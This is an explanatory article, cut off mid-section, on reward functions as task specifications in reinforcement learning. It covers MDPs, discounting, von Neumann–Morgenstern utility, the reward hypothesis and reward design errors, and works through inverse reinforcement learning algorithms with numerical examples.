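# Reward functions as task specifications in inverse and preference-based reinforcement learning

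## Markov decision processes, rewards and preferences

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, where the reward is a numerical signal. The agent may be a program that plays backgammon, a robot, or a system that picks advertisements for a web page. Someone has to choose the reward function, the rule that sets how much each event earns, and this rule specifies what the agent should do. Writing it by hand is hard. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites an example from earlier work, the difficulty of putting a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or on a clean fork dropped on the floor.

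Two families of methods try to infer a reward function from a person's behaviour or judgements, so that the person doesn't have to specify numerical rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which a demonstrator's recorded actions make sense. An agent can then train on the recovered function, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, and so pursue the demonstrator's apparent goal in its own way. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the method fits a reward function to many such choices. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the more familiar name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and describes its appeal as not having to design rewards by hand.

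Inverse and preference-based reinforcement learning both assume that what the person wants can be written as a reward function, summed over time, with later rewards counting for less. This is a substantive assumption with several separable parts, and examining it requires concepts from the theory of sequential decisions and the theory of rational preference.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a sequential decision is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a constant discount factor γ, here with 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Similarly, a Markov reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on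 how the agent reached the current state.

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions: in each state it fixes which action to take, or with what probability to take each one. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on; a segment is a short piece of one. If r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards along the way, the return of the trajectory is their discounted sum:

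G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Since transitions may be random, the same policy can produce different returns on different occasions. The value function averages over them, and the action-value function does the same after a first action of one's choosing:

V^π(s) = the expected return from starting in s and following π

Q^π(s, a) = the expected return from starting in s, taking a, and following π from then on

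A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Writing V⋆ and Q⋆ for the values of an optimal policy, Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the recursive equations that tie them together, due to Richard Bellman:

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′), summing over next states s′

V⋆(s) = the largest Q⋆(s, a) over all actions a

For example, a machine can be either worn or repaired. A worn machine earns 1 each day its owner runs it. The owner can instead spend a day repairing it, which earns nothing, after which it earns 2 a day forever. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

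| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worn | run | 1 | worn | 17.2 |
| worn | repair | 0 | repaired | 18 |
| repaired | run | 2 | repaired | 20 |

The bottom row has the value 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Repairing today therefore has the value 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Running the worn machine for one more day and repairing it tomorrow has the value 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, and never repairing it has the value 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The optimal policy is to repair at once.

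### What the discount does

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so 100 points in ten steps count for as much as about 35 points now. At twenty steps the weight is about 0.12. The weights from the current step onward add up to 10, which keeps the infinite sum finite. Murphy also interprets discounting as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. At γ = 0.9 that probability is one in ten, and the chance of surviving ten steps is also about 0.35.

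The discount γ is partly a technical convenience, but it also changes what the agent ought to do, so the task is specified by the reward and the discount together. In the machine example, with the same rewards, running the worn machine for ever has the value 1 / (1 − γ) and repairing it has the value 2γ / (1 − γ), so repair is better only if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.4 the values are 1.67 for running and 1.33 for repairing, and the optimal policy is to let the machine stay worn. Murphy gives a similar example of a short corridor with a reward at one end. At γ = 0 the agent has a reason to move only when it is right next to the goal. At γ = 1, in the middle of the corridor, walking away from the goal is as good as walking towards it, since the agent can always turn round. At γ = 0.9 the agent takes the shortest path. Murphy concludes that the designer has to choose γ to fit the desired behaviour,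 just as with the reward function.

A fixed discount also makes the trade-off between consecutive steps constant, which does not fit some reasonable preferences. If each further step multiplies the weight on reward by 0.9, the agent trades reward between day 100 and day 101 at the same rate as between today and tomorrow, whatever it is doing at the time.

### Why an optimal policy needs no memory

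Every finite MDP with γ below 1 has a policy that is optimal from every starting state and is both stationary (the same rule at every step) and deterministic (no randomising). Letting the policy depend on the entire past, or change its rule over time, therefore does not improve the best achievable expected return.

The lecture notes RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* prove that an optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness. The proof fixes a starting state and any policy, which may depend on the full history, and counts how often the policy visits each state-action pair, giving a visit at step t the weight γᵗ. The policy's value is the sum over all pairs of the pair's reward times its discounted count. Some algebra shows that a memoryless policy has the same counts, and hence the same value, if it takes each action a in state s with probability equal to that action's share of the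 counts for s. Memory therefore does not increase the value achievable from any given starting state. The rest of the proof shows that a policy that takes an action with the highest Q⋆ in each state is optimal from every starting state. This policy can be made deterministic by picking one such action in each state, with ties broken arbitrarily.

The counting works because the reward depends only on the state and action. If the same state-action pair could earn 5 on one visit and 0 on the next, depending on what came before, the counts would no longer determine the value.

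Whatever the reward function in an MDP, some policy that uses neither memory nor randomness is optimal. This limits the tasks an MDP can specify. If a goal requires the agent to remember something that the state leaves out, so that every memoryless policy falls short, then no Markov reward on those states with a fixed discount can express the goal, because any such reward would make at least one memoryless policy optimal. The missing information can be added to the state, but only if the designer knows what it is.

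### Preferences, lotteries and utility

Decision theory offers an account of where the numbers in a reward function might come from, and it starts with preferences. A ≽ B means that a person finds A at least as good as B. If B ≽ A also holds, the person is indifferent between them; otherwise, the person strictly prefers A. The objects of preference include lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars, a 30 per cent chance of 300 dollars and a 20 per cent chance of 200 dollars.

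In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated four conditions on preferences over lotteries, now called the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues explain several of them in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), using an apple, a banana and a piece of chocolate as examples.

1. *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana is fine. Having no view at all about how they compare is not.
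2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence.* Mixing the same third thing into two options does not change their order. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin of the same weight that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
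4. *Continuity.* If the apple is at least as good as the banana, and the banana at least as good as the chocolate, then some coin weight makes the person indifferent between a banana for certain and a flip for the apple or the chocolate.

The expected utility theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility.

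Continuity allows a ranking to be expressed in numbers. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate a utility of 0, and a person is indifferent between a sure banana and a 70 per cent chance of the apple (with chocolate otherwise), the banana's utility must be 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary. With 90 for the apple and 20 for the chocolate, the banana's utility is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69, and this second function ranks every lottery as the first does. Utility is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means one may multiply it by any positive number and add any constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in scale and zero point but describe the same heat. Every such transformation keeps the banana seven tenths of the way from chocolate to apple. Squaring the original utilities would put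 the banana at 0.49, which would preserve the order of the three foods but change the order of some gambles.

Rewards can also be rescaled without changing decisions, but adding a constant is harmless only when all policies collect it equally often. In the machine example, doubling every reward doubles every value and adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every value, and neither changes any decision. But if a robot loses 1 point for each step until it finds the exit and gets nothing afterwards, adding 1 to each step before the exit makes every reward zero, so the robot has no reason to leave. Bowling and colleagues fix the utility of an empty history at zero, which leaves only the scale of the reward free.

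In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of "7" means nothing until one knows which preferences the whole reward function represents. They treat the reward as the form of a goal and preferences over behaviour as its meaning. Some philosophers hold that utility corresponds to something real, such as the strength of a desire, and that introspection could be further evidence about it. Others regard utility as a convenient summary of preferences. This disagreement matters for methods that infer rewards from people. If the summary view is right, two utility functions that rank every lottery the same way describe the same facts, so an inference method that cannot distinguish them misses nothing.

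### The reward hypothesis

Expected-utility theory applies to Markov decision processes because following a policy from a given state produces a prospect, which is a lottery over trajectories. Suppose each attempt to repair the machine succeeds only half the time. The policy "keep trying" then yields a return of 18 with probability 1/2, 16.2 with probability 1/4, 14.58 with probability 1/8, and so on, for an average of about 16.4. If the return is the utility of a trajectory, the value function is its expected utility, and an agent that maximises value is a special kind of expected-utility maximiser.

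Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, turned this modelling practice into a general thesis in 2004. His reward hypothesis states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can ...". A scalar is a single number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that Sutton meant the hypothesis to organise thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis did earlier, and that the field has since come close to treating it as a presupposition.

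The hypothesis as worded is too vague to prove or refute. Bowling and colleagues make it precise phrase by phrase. They take goals and purposes to be preferences over lotteries on histories, where a history is a finite record of what the agent observed and did. On their reading, a reward function captures a goal if and only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the preferences do, so agreeing on the best policy is not enough.

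The vNM axioms supply a utility for each whole history. One can always split this utility into per-step rewards by setting each reward to the change in utility at that step. These rewards sum to the right total, so the reward hypothesis holds immediately, but each reward may now depend on the entire preceding history. For example, if a patrol robot should visit every room once, it should receive a reward the first time it enters the kitchen but not the second. That reward is not Markov unless the state records which rooms the robot has visited. For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must satisfy a fifth condition beyond the four vNM axioms, about how they behave over time.

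### Defining a task and expressing it

Abel and colleagues separate two questions that the reward hypothesis combines. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. The task-definition question is what a task is, and the task-expression question is which signal Alice can use to convey the task to Bob. Abel and colleagues propose treating reward as an answer only to the expression question. Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive, and she may think of the task in words, as a picture of the finished result, or as a list of things to avoid. She translates the task into a reward function, and one can then ask whether that function expresses it faithfully.

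Judging whether a reward function expresses a task requires a separate account of what a task is. A task has to include more than the optimal policy. In a textbook grid world, an agent should reach a goal square and can also walk into a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, walking into the fire and idling at the start are both just non-optimal, though Alice, who sets the task, surely cares about the difference. Abel and colleagues therefore allow richer tasks. Alice may divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, or give a policy ordering, which ranks policies from better to worse and may be partial. She may also rank trajectories, for example to ask for "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that the halfway point in under twenty". A reward function expresses the task in a given environment if the values it induces from the start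 state (or the returns, for trajectories) agree with every comparison Alice has made.

Designers also use rewards to help the agent learn faster. This use is easy to confuse with specifying the task, and the added rewards can change the task without the designer noticing. Murphy mentions a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

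In inverse and preference-based reinforcement learning, Alice's task is the same, but an algorithm now derives the reward function from her comparisons or from the actions of a demonstrator, who may or may not be Alice. If no Markov reward faithfully expresses her task, an algorithm that searches only among Markov rewards can still return the one that best fits its data, and Bob will maximise that reward.

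## Why a reward function is called the most succinct definition of a task

An algorithm can learn from a demonstrator by copying the actions directly. Researchers who infer a reward function instead usually argue that it describes the task better than a policy does, because it is shorter and stays useful when circumstances change. The standard wording of this argument dates from 2000.

### Where the phrase comes from

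Inverse reinforcement learning began with Russell (1998), who asked in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* which reward signal, if any, an observed behaviour optimises. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell also pointed out that a reward function transfers more readily than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can spoil a policy.

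In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Russell and Andrew Ng describe the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018). The paper characterises the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and gives three algorithms for choosing among them. These results don't settle whether rewards are shorter than policies or remain valid under more changes.

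Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the phrase and call it a "presupposition" on which the entire field of reinforcement learning rests. They say that learning the reward function therefore seems a natural approach. A McGill University lecture slide (2024) still labels the claim "Presupposition". Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, cites the phrase as an example of a practical motive for using rewards, and adds that nobody had established that Markov decision processes suit general-purpose use, such as modelling human preferences.

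### Succinct

In a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a policy table needs one entry for each of the 10,000 cells. If the agent can move in four directions, each entry takes 2 bits, so the table takes 20,000 bits. A reward function that gives 1 for reaching a goal cell and 0 otherwise only needs to specify that cell, which takes 14 bits.

An experiment by Abbeel and Ng shows what an algorithm can gain by learning a reward function instead of a policy. They used grids of 128 by 128 cells, where each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. They divided each grid into 64 square blocks and gave each block a one in ten chance of carrying a positive reward, so 64 numbers, most of them zero, described the whole reward function. An algorithm that inferred these numbers came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. An algorithm that copied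 the expert's action in every cell it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. Two others learned one rule of action for each block and never reached the expert's level, because the optimal policy varies within blocks.

The experimenters had built these worlds so that a compact reward existed, and they told the algorithm where the block boundaries were. The result therefore shows the benefit of a succinct reward when one exists. Abbeel and Ng cite biomechanics as evidence that one often does, because researchers in that field had found that simple criteria account for complicated movements. For example, one model explains primate limb movements by assuming that the animals minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

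Some rewards are as long as a policy, however. Take any deterministic policy π and define

r(s, a) = +1 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise.

An agent that follows π receives a reward of 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so π is optimal. But writing this reward down requires the whole policy table. The construction works for every deterministic policy, even one chosen at random, so the existence of a reward function for a behaviour is no evidence that the behaviour has a short description. The theoretical case for rewards also rests on theorems that do not limit how long the reward function has to be. The only theoretical justification Pitis knew of for representing complex preferences with ordinary MDPs was Ng and Russell's theorem on the rewards that make a policy optimal. Pitis proves a related theorem, which shows that any behaviour that meets certain axioms of rationality is optimal for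 some reward function at any fixed discount.

A counting argument shows that most policies cannot be specified by a short reward function. The grid has 4^10,000 deterministic policies, or 2^20,000. There are fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, so if a planner breaks ties in a fixed way, rewards of that length can specify only a tiny fraction of the policies. The claim that rewards are succinct is therefore an empirical claim about the tasks people set. It is plausible where people care about a few outcomes rather than every move.

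The comparison of 14 bits with 20,000 also leaves out the transition probabilities and the program that solves the MDP, both of which are needed to get a policy from the reward. If a description of a policy may use these too, then "solve the MDP for this reward" describes an optimal policy and is longer than the reward by only a fixed amount. Conversely, "give reward 1 for copying this policy" describes a reward and is longer than the policy by only a fixed amount. So with the transitions given and unlimited computation, neither kind of description can be much shorter than the other. A goal-cell reward does, however, separate what the designer wants from how the world works.

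A reward function is also short compared with a description of general preferences. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from preferences that satisfy only the vNM axioms. Describing them may require a separate number for each trajectory, and on the grid, 20 moves from a single starting cell allow about a trillion sequences of actions. If the person's ranking of possible futures never depends on the past, two numbers per transition are enough, or 80,000 for the grid. A further condition reduces this to one number per transition, the ordinary reward. These reductions apply only to people whose preferences meet the conditions.

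### Robust and transferable

Suppose a delivery van can reach a customer in three steps over a bridge or in five steps by a ring road. The reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The bridge route has a return of 0.9² = 0.81 and the ring road 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the optimal policy takes the bridge. Then the city closes the bridge, and any attempt to cross leaves the van where it is.

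| Specification | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy table | arrives in three steps | stays at the barrier |
| Reward for copying the policy | arrives in three steps | stays at the barrier |
| Reward for arriving | arrives in three steps | arrives in five steps |

A van that follows the old table keeps driving at the barrier. With the arrival reward, a planner that knows about the closure finds the ring road. The copying reward fails as the table does, because each attempt to cross still earns 1. Repeated attempts have a total value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, which no policy can exceed. So not every reward function transfers, and the arrival reward does because it refers to an outcome the customer still wants after the closure.

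The van also has to learn about the closure and plan again, which may take a lot of computation, and the reward doesn't help with either. The arrival reward also doesn't cover everything that might matter on the new route. If the ring road runs past a school, the designer may want the van to slow down there, but the reward doesn't reflect this because the old route had no school on it. Some tasks have no adequate reward to transfer. Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can capture certain tasks, and a task can also lack a single reward that works across several environments.

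### The description of the state

A reward of 1 for reaching a cell is short because the state already records which cell the agent occupies. If the state were a camera image, the reward would have to include a way of recognising the goal, which could be a large neural network. Abbeel and Ng note that the "true" reward for driving may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness". Happiness is difficult to express as a function of the states in the model.

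Abbeel and Ng's method assumes that a person has supplied features, numerical properties of a state such as a car's lane or its distance from the car ahead, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Their driving simulator had 15 features, so a reward function consisted of 15 weights. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, the method could represent any Markov reward, but the reward would then be a table larger than the policy. Using fewer features makes the reward shorter, but it may miss something. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loss is limited if what the features miss is small in every state. This guarantee offers little protection against a rare catastrophe that no feature registers, because what the features miss in that state is large.

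### Reward as a definition and as a learning signal

The shortest reward function is often hard to learn from. An agent that starts by moving at random on the 100-by-100 grid will typically take tens of thousands of steps to find the goal cell, and until then every reward it receives is zero. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) notes that designers use such sparse rewards less often in practice because current algorithms learn poorly from infrequent signals. Designers instead write dense rewards, which give feedback before the agent reaches the goal.

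A reward function therefore both defines the task and guides the agent's learning. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asks for a reward that captures what people intend and also lets the agent learn efficiently. These aims can require different functions. Suppose an agent can plan only three steps ahead and its goal is ten steps away. A reward given only at the goal defines the task correctly, but it is too far away to affect the agent's first plan. Small rewards along the way can lead the agent to the goal, even though the designer doesn't value the intermediate steps themselves. Satinder Singh and colleagues studied this situation in 2010 and found that the best reward to give a limited agent may differ from the designer's own measure of success.

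Potential-based shaping adds guidance without changing which policies are optimal. Other additions, such as the bonus for touching the ball in Murphy's soccer example, can change the task.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers are also limited because they test a reward only in the situations they think of, and the agent then encounters others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a written reward as an observation about the intended reward, not as its definition. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives through it.

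Their method assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the environment the designer had in mind. Let w be the weights of the true reward on a set of features, and w̃ the weights that Alice wrote. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that the robot collects in Alice's training environment when it pursues w̃. Then

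P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

where β measures how good a designer Alice is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to turn this around and obtain a probability for each possible w. Alice's training environment contains no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero whatever she writes, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. Her reward is therefore no evidence about lava at all, even if it contains an explicit zero for it.

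The robot then needs a way to act on its uncertainty, and averaging over the possible reward functions would discard it. If the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, their mean is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava as if Alice had meant to give it a weight of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible reward functions and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. The robot then treats lava as having a weight of −10 and goes round it.

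They tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while each test map was 5 per cent lava. In one condition, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed throughout training but disagreed about lava, because one gave lava the same reading as the target. In two harder conditions, the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell instead of terrain labels. The written reward came from a regression on samples of the three familiar terrains in one of these, and from a classifier that could recognise only those three in the other. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

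The robot that treated the reward as evidence avoided lava far better than the literal one. All methods did much worse with the classifier, which could label a lava cell as the target before the robot reasoned about rewards. The experiments also used no human subjects. The experimenters drew the written rewards at random in the simpler conditions and set them by hand in the harder ones. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it could ask the designer about such cases.

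If a written reward shows what its designer wants only in combination with the environment it was written for, then "definition" is too strong a word in the phrase "the most succinct definition of a task." A full description of the task would have to include both the reward and the environment.

### How people write rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) condense the textbook advice into one line, "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They examined how far 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving follow it, including every one they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue. For ten of these, they tried to reconstruct the complete reward function, usually by writing to the researchers, and then applied eight checks for common errors.

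Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 reward functions included terms that encouraged a way of driving instead of measuring a result, and that another 2 arguably did. They acknowledge that this classification is partly subjective, because the researchers who designed the rewards seldom said which terms they meant as guidance. The terms rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping to one lane or steering straight at all times. Each term encodes part of a policy as a reward and, like the copying reward, fails when circumstances change. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

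Two of the other checks compare the reward with human judgement, one on pairs of trajectories and the other on risk. Muslimani and colleagues use a driving example in which the return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked, and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward ranks it above staying parked. The two options are equal only when the chance of a crash reaches one in six. To make them equal at one crash in a million trips, the designer would have to set the return for a crash at about −10 million. Most, and often all, of the published reward functions that Knox and colleagues tested failed their first three checks, which look for unsafe guidance, disagreement with people's rankings, and unacceptable tolerance of risk.

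Knox and colleagues also found that designers commonly adjust a reward, train an agent, look at its behaviour and adjust again. Abbeel and Ng had described the same habit in 2004. The resulting reward can overfit, meaning that it works only with the algorithm and environment used for the tuning. Muslimani and colleagues cite *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Serena Booth and colleagues, for this problem, and report that practitioners in that work struggled to write good rewards for a small test task called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent should avoid hunger but can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so it is tempting to reward drinking as well.

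A designer could catch some of these errors before training by comparing the reward with a person's preferences. Muslimani and colleagues propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or lotteries over trajectories, and the designer ranks the same items by expected return. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

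In the driving example, suppose a person ranks the safe trip first, then staying parked, then the one-in-ten chance of a crash, and the certain crash last. The reward reverses the middle two. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. All pairs count equally, so a disagreement over the risk of a crash counts the same as one over two harmless trips. A designer still has to look at which pairs are wrong.

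Muslimani and colleagues tested the score by asking 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty that matched an expert's preferences. With the score, the practitioners chose a reward function that trained a good policy 41 per cent more often than when they saw only the reward functions. The score also cut their reported mental workload by a factor of 1.5, and nine of the 11 preferred having it. The differences were statistically significant, but the study was small and involved selecting rewards, which is easier than writing them. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the approach from tuning rewards to learning them. Once a person has ranked enough trajectories to check a reward function, an algorithm can use the same rankings to fit one.

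## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, so nobody has to rank anything. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains a demonstrator's policy or a set of recorded trajectories, given a Markov decision process that lacks a reward function. In the classical version, the learner sees every state perfectly and knows the available actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ.

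The survey's running example is a self-driving car merging onto a congested freeway. A model of how cars move supplies the transitions. Recordings of earlier merges contain the cars' positions and the drivers' actions, but not the weights those drivers gave to speed and safety.

To infer the weights, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function produces the observed behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Under this assumption, if a driver brakes to let another car in, the learner can discard every reward function under which some other action had a higher Q⋆.

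### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell describe exactly which reward functions survive this test. They let the reward depend on the state alone, so that R is a column of numbers, one for each state. They also relabel the actions so that a₁ stands for whatever the demonstrator does in each state. The demonstrator's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

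(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Reading from right to left, the factors work as follows.

- R lists the reward of each state.
- P_a1 is a table of transition probabilities under a₁, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so its entries are the discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state. Multiplying these visits by R gives V^π, the value of the demonstrator's policy from each state.
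- P_a is the same table for the alternative action. Multiplying V^π by P_a1 − P_a gives the expected value of the next state after a₁ minus the expected value of the next state after a.

The inequality must hold in every row, which means the demonstrator would not gain in any state by taking action a once and then returning to the usual policy. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from Bellman's equations, where the current reward R(s) drops out of the comparison because it is the same for every action. Checking single deviations is enough because a policy that no single deviation can improve is optimal.

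For example, suppose a person moves between two rooms, room 1 and room 2. From either room, one action always leads to room 2 and the other always leads to room 1. The person always chooses room 2. With γ = 0.9, the values of this policy are

V(1) = R(1) + 0.9R(2) + 0.81R(2) + … = R(1) + 9R(2)

V(2) = R(2) + 0.9R(2) + 0.81R(2) + … = 10R(2)

In both rooms, the condition requires V(2) − V(1) ≥ 0, which simplifies to R(2) ≥ R(1) for every γ between 0 and 1.

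The solutions therefore include rewards of 0 and 1, −50 and −3, and 7 and 7, as well as zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The person may find room 2 slightly nicer, may loathe room 1, or may not care and go to room 2 out of habit. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. It persists even when the learner knows the entire policy, and a general theory of it also covers irrational demonstrators.

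### Choosing one of the solutions

The condition is a set of linear inequalities in R, so linear programming can search the solutions efficiently, given a linear criterion for choosing among them. Ng and Russell prefer reward functions that maximise the gap in Q between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, summed over all states.

In the example, the gap in each room is 0.9 × (R(2) − R(1)), so the total is 1.8 × (R(2) − R(1)). The total has no maximum, because doubling the rewards doubles it. Slides from Brown University (2024) therefore list a limit on the size of the rewards as necessary. The criterion selects R(1) = −1 and R(2) = 1 if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and R(1) = 0 and R(2) = 1 if they must lie between 0 and 1.

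Ng and Russell also subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. As The Gradient explains, the penalty favours simple reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states. In the example, with rewards between −1 and 1, moving either reward one unit away from zero adds 1.8 to the total gap and λ to the penalty. The selected rewards are still −1 and 1 if λ is below 1.8, but both are zero if λ is above 1.8, which is the useless solution that the criterion was supposed to exclude.

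The person behaves the same way in all these cases, so the differences between the selected rewards come entirely from the analyst. Preferring clear gaps and small rewards is a reasonable default, but it is not evidence of how strongly the person dislikes room 1.

### Matching feature expectations

Demonstrators rarely supply a complete policy. They leave a limited number of trajectories, and many problems have too many states for a separate reward in each. The weighted sum of features that Abbeel and Ng use as the reward, w · φ(s), deals with both difficulties. The expected return of a policy π is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations μ(π), the discounted feature totals that the policy collects on average:

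μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

expected return of π = w · μ(π)

Suppose driving has two features, being in the right lane and colliding with another car, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A car that never leaves the right lane has a feature expectation of 10 for the lane. If the demonstrator's feature expectations are 8 and 0.1 and the learner's are 7.7 and 0.1, the two sets differ by 0.3 in total. Because Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, the expected returns differ by at most 0.3 for any such weights, including ones that reward collisions. A learner can therefore nearly match the demonstrator's performance without knowing what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

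Their algorithm looks for such a match in rounds.

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If this margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train an optimal policy for these weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. By then, at least one policy in the collection performs at most ε worse than the demonstrator under the true weights. Since these weights are unknown, the designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the agent can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average feature expectations match the demonstrator's.

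They also give a formula for how many demonstrations are enough. With 15 features and γ = 0.9, about 77,000 trajectories are enough to come within 5 per cent of the largest possible return with 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst-case figure, but their driving experiment used a single two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles.

In that experiment, the car drove faster than all the other traffic and sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of the two researchers demonstrated each style in the simulator. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection. Three of the styles show how the inferred weights relate to the behaviour. A collision value of 1 would mean constant collision.

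| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned policy | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions above all | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

The learned policies reproduced all five driving styles, as judged by eye, because the experiment had no true reward to measure them against. The inferred weights mostly make sense too, but the weight on collisions is slightly positive for the middle-lane driver, who was indifferent to them. The theorems allow this because they guarantee the policy's performance but nothing about the weights.

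### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Assuming that a person always chooses optimally makes the inferred reward sensitive to single mistakes. If the person with two rooms goes to room 1 once in a hundred choices, both choices are optimal only if R(1) = R(2), so one lapse would cancel the evidence from the other 99 choices.

The usual remedy is the Boltzmann-rational model, named after a distribution in physics. It makes better actions exponentially more likely:

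P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q⋆(s, a))

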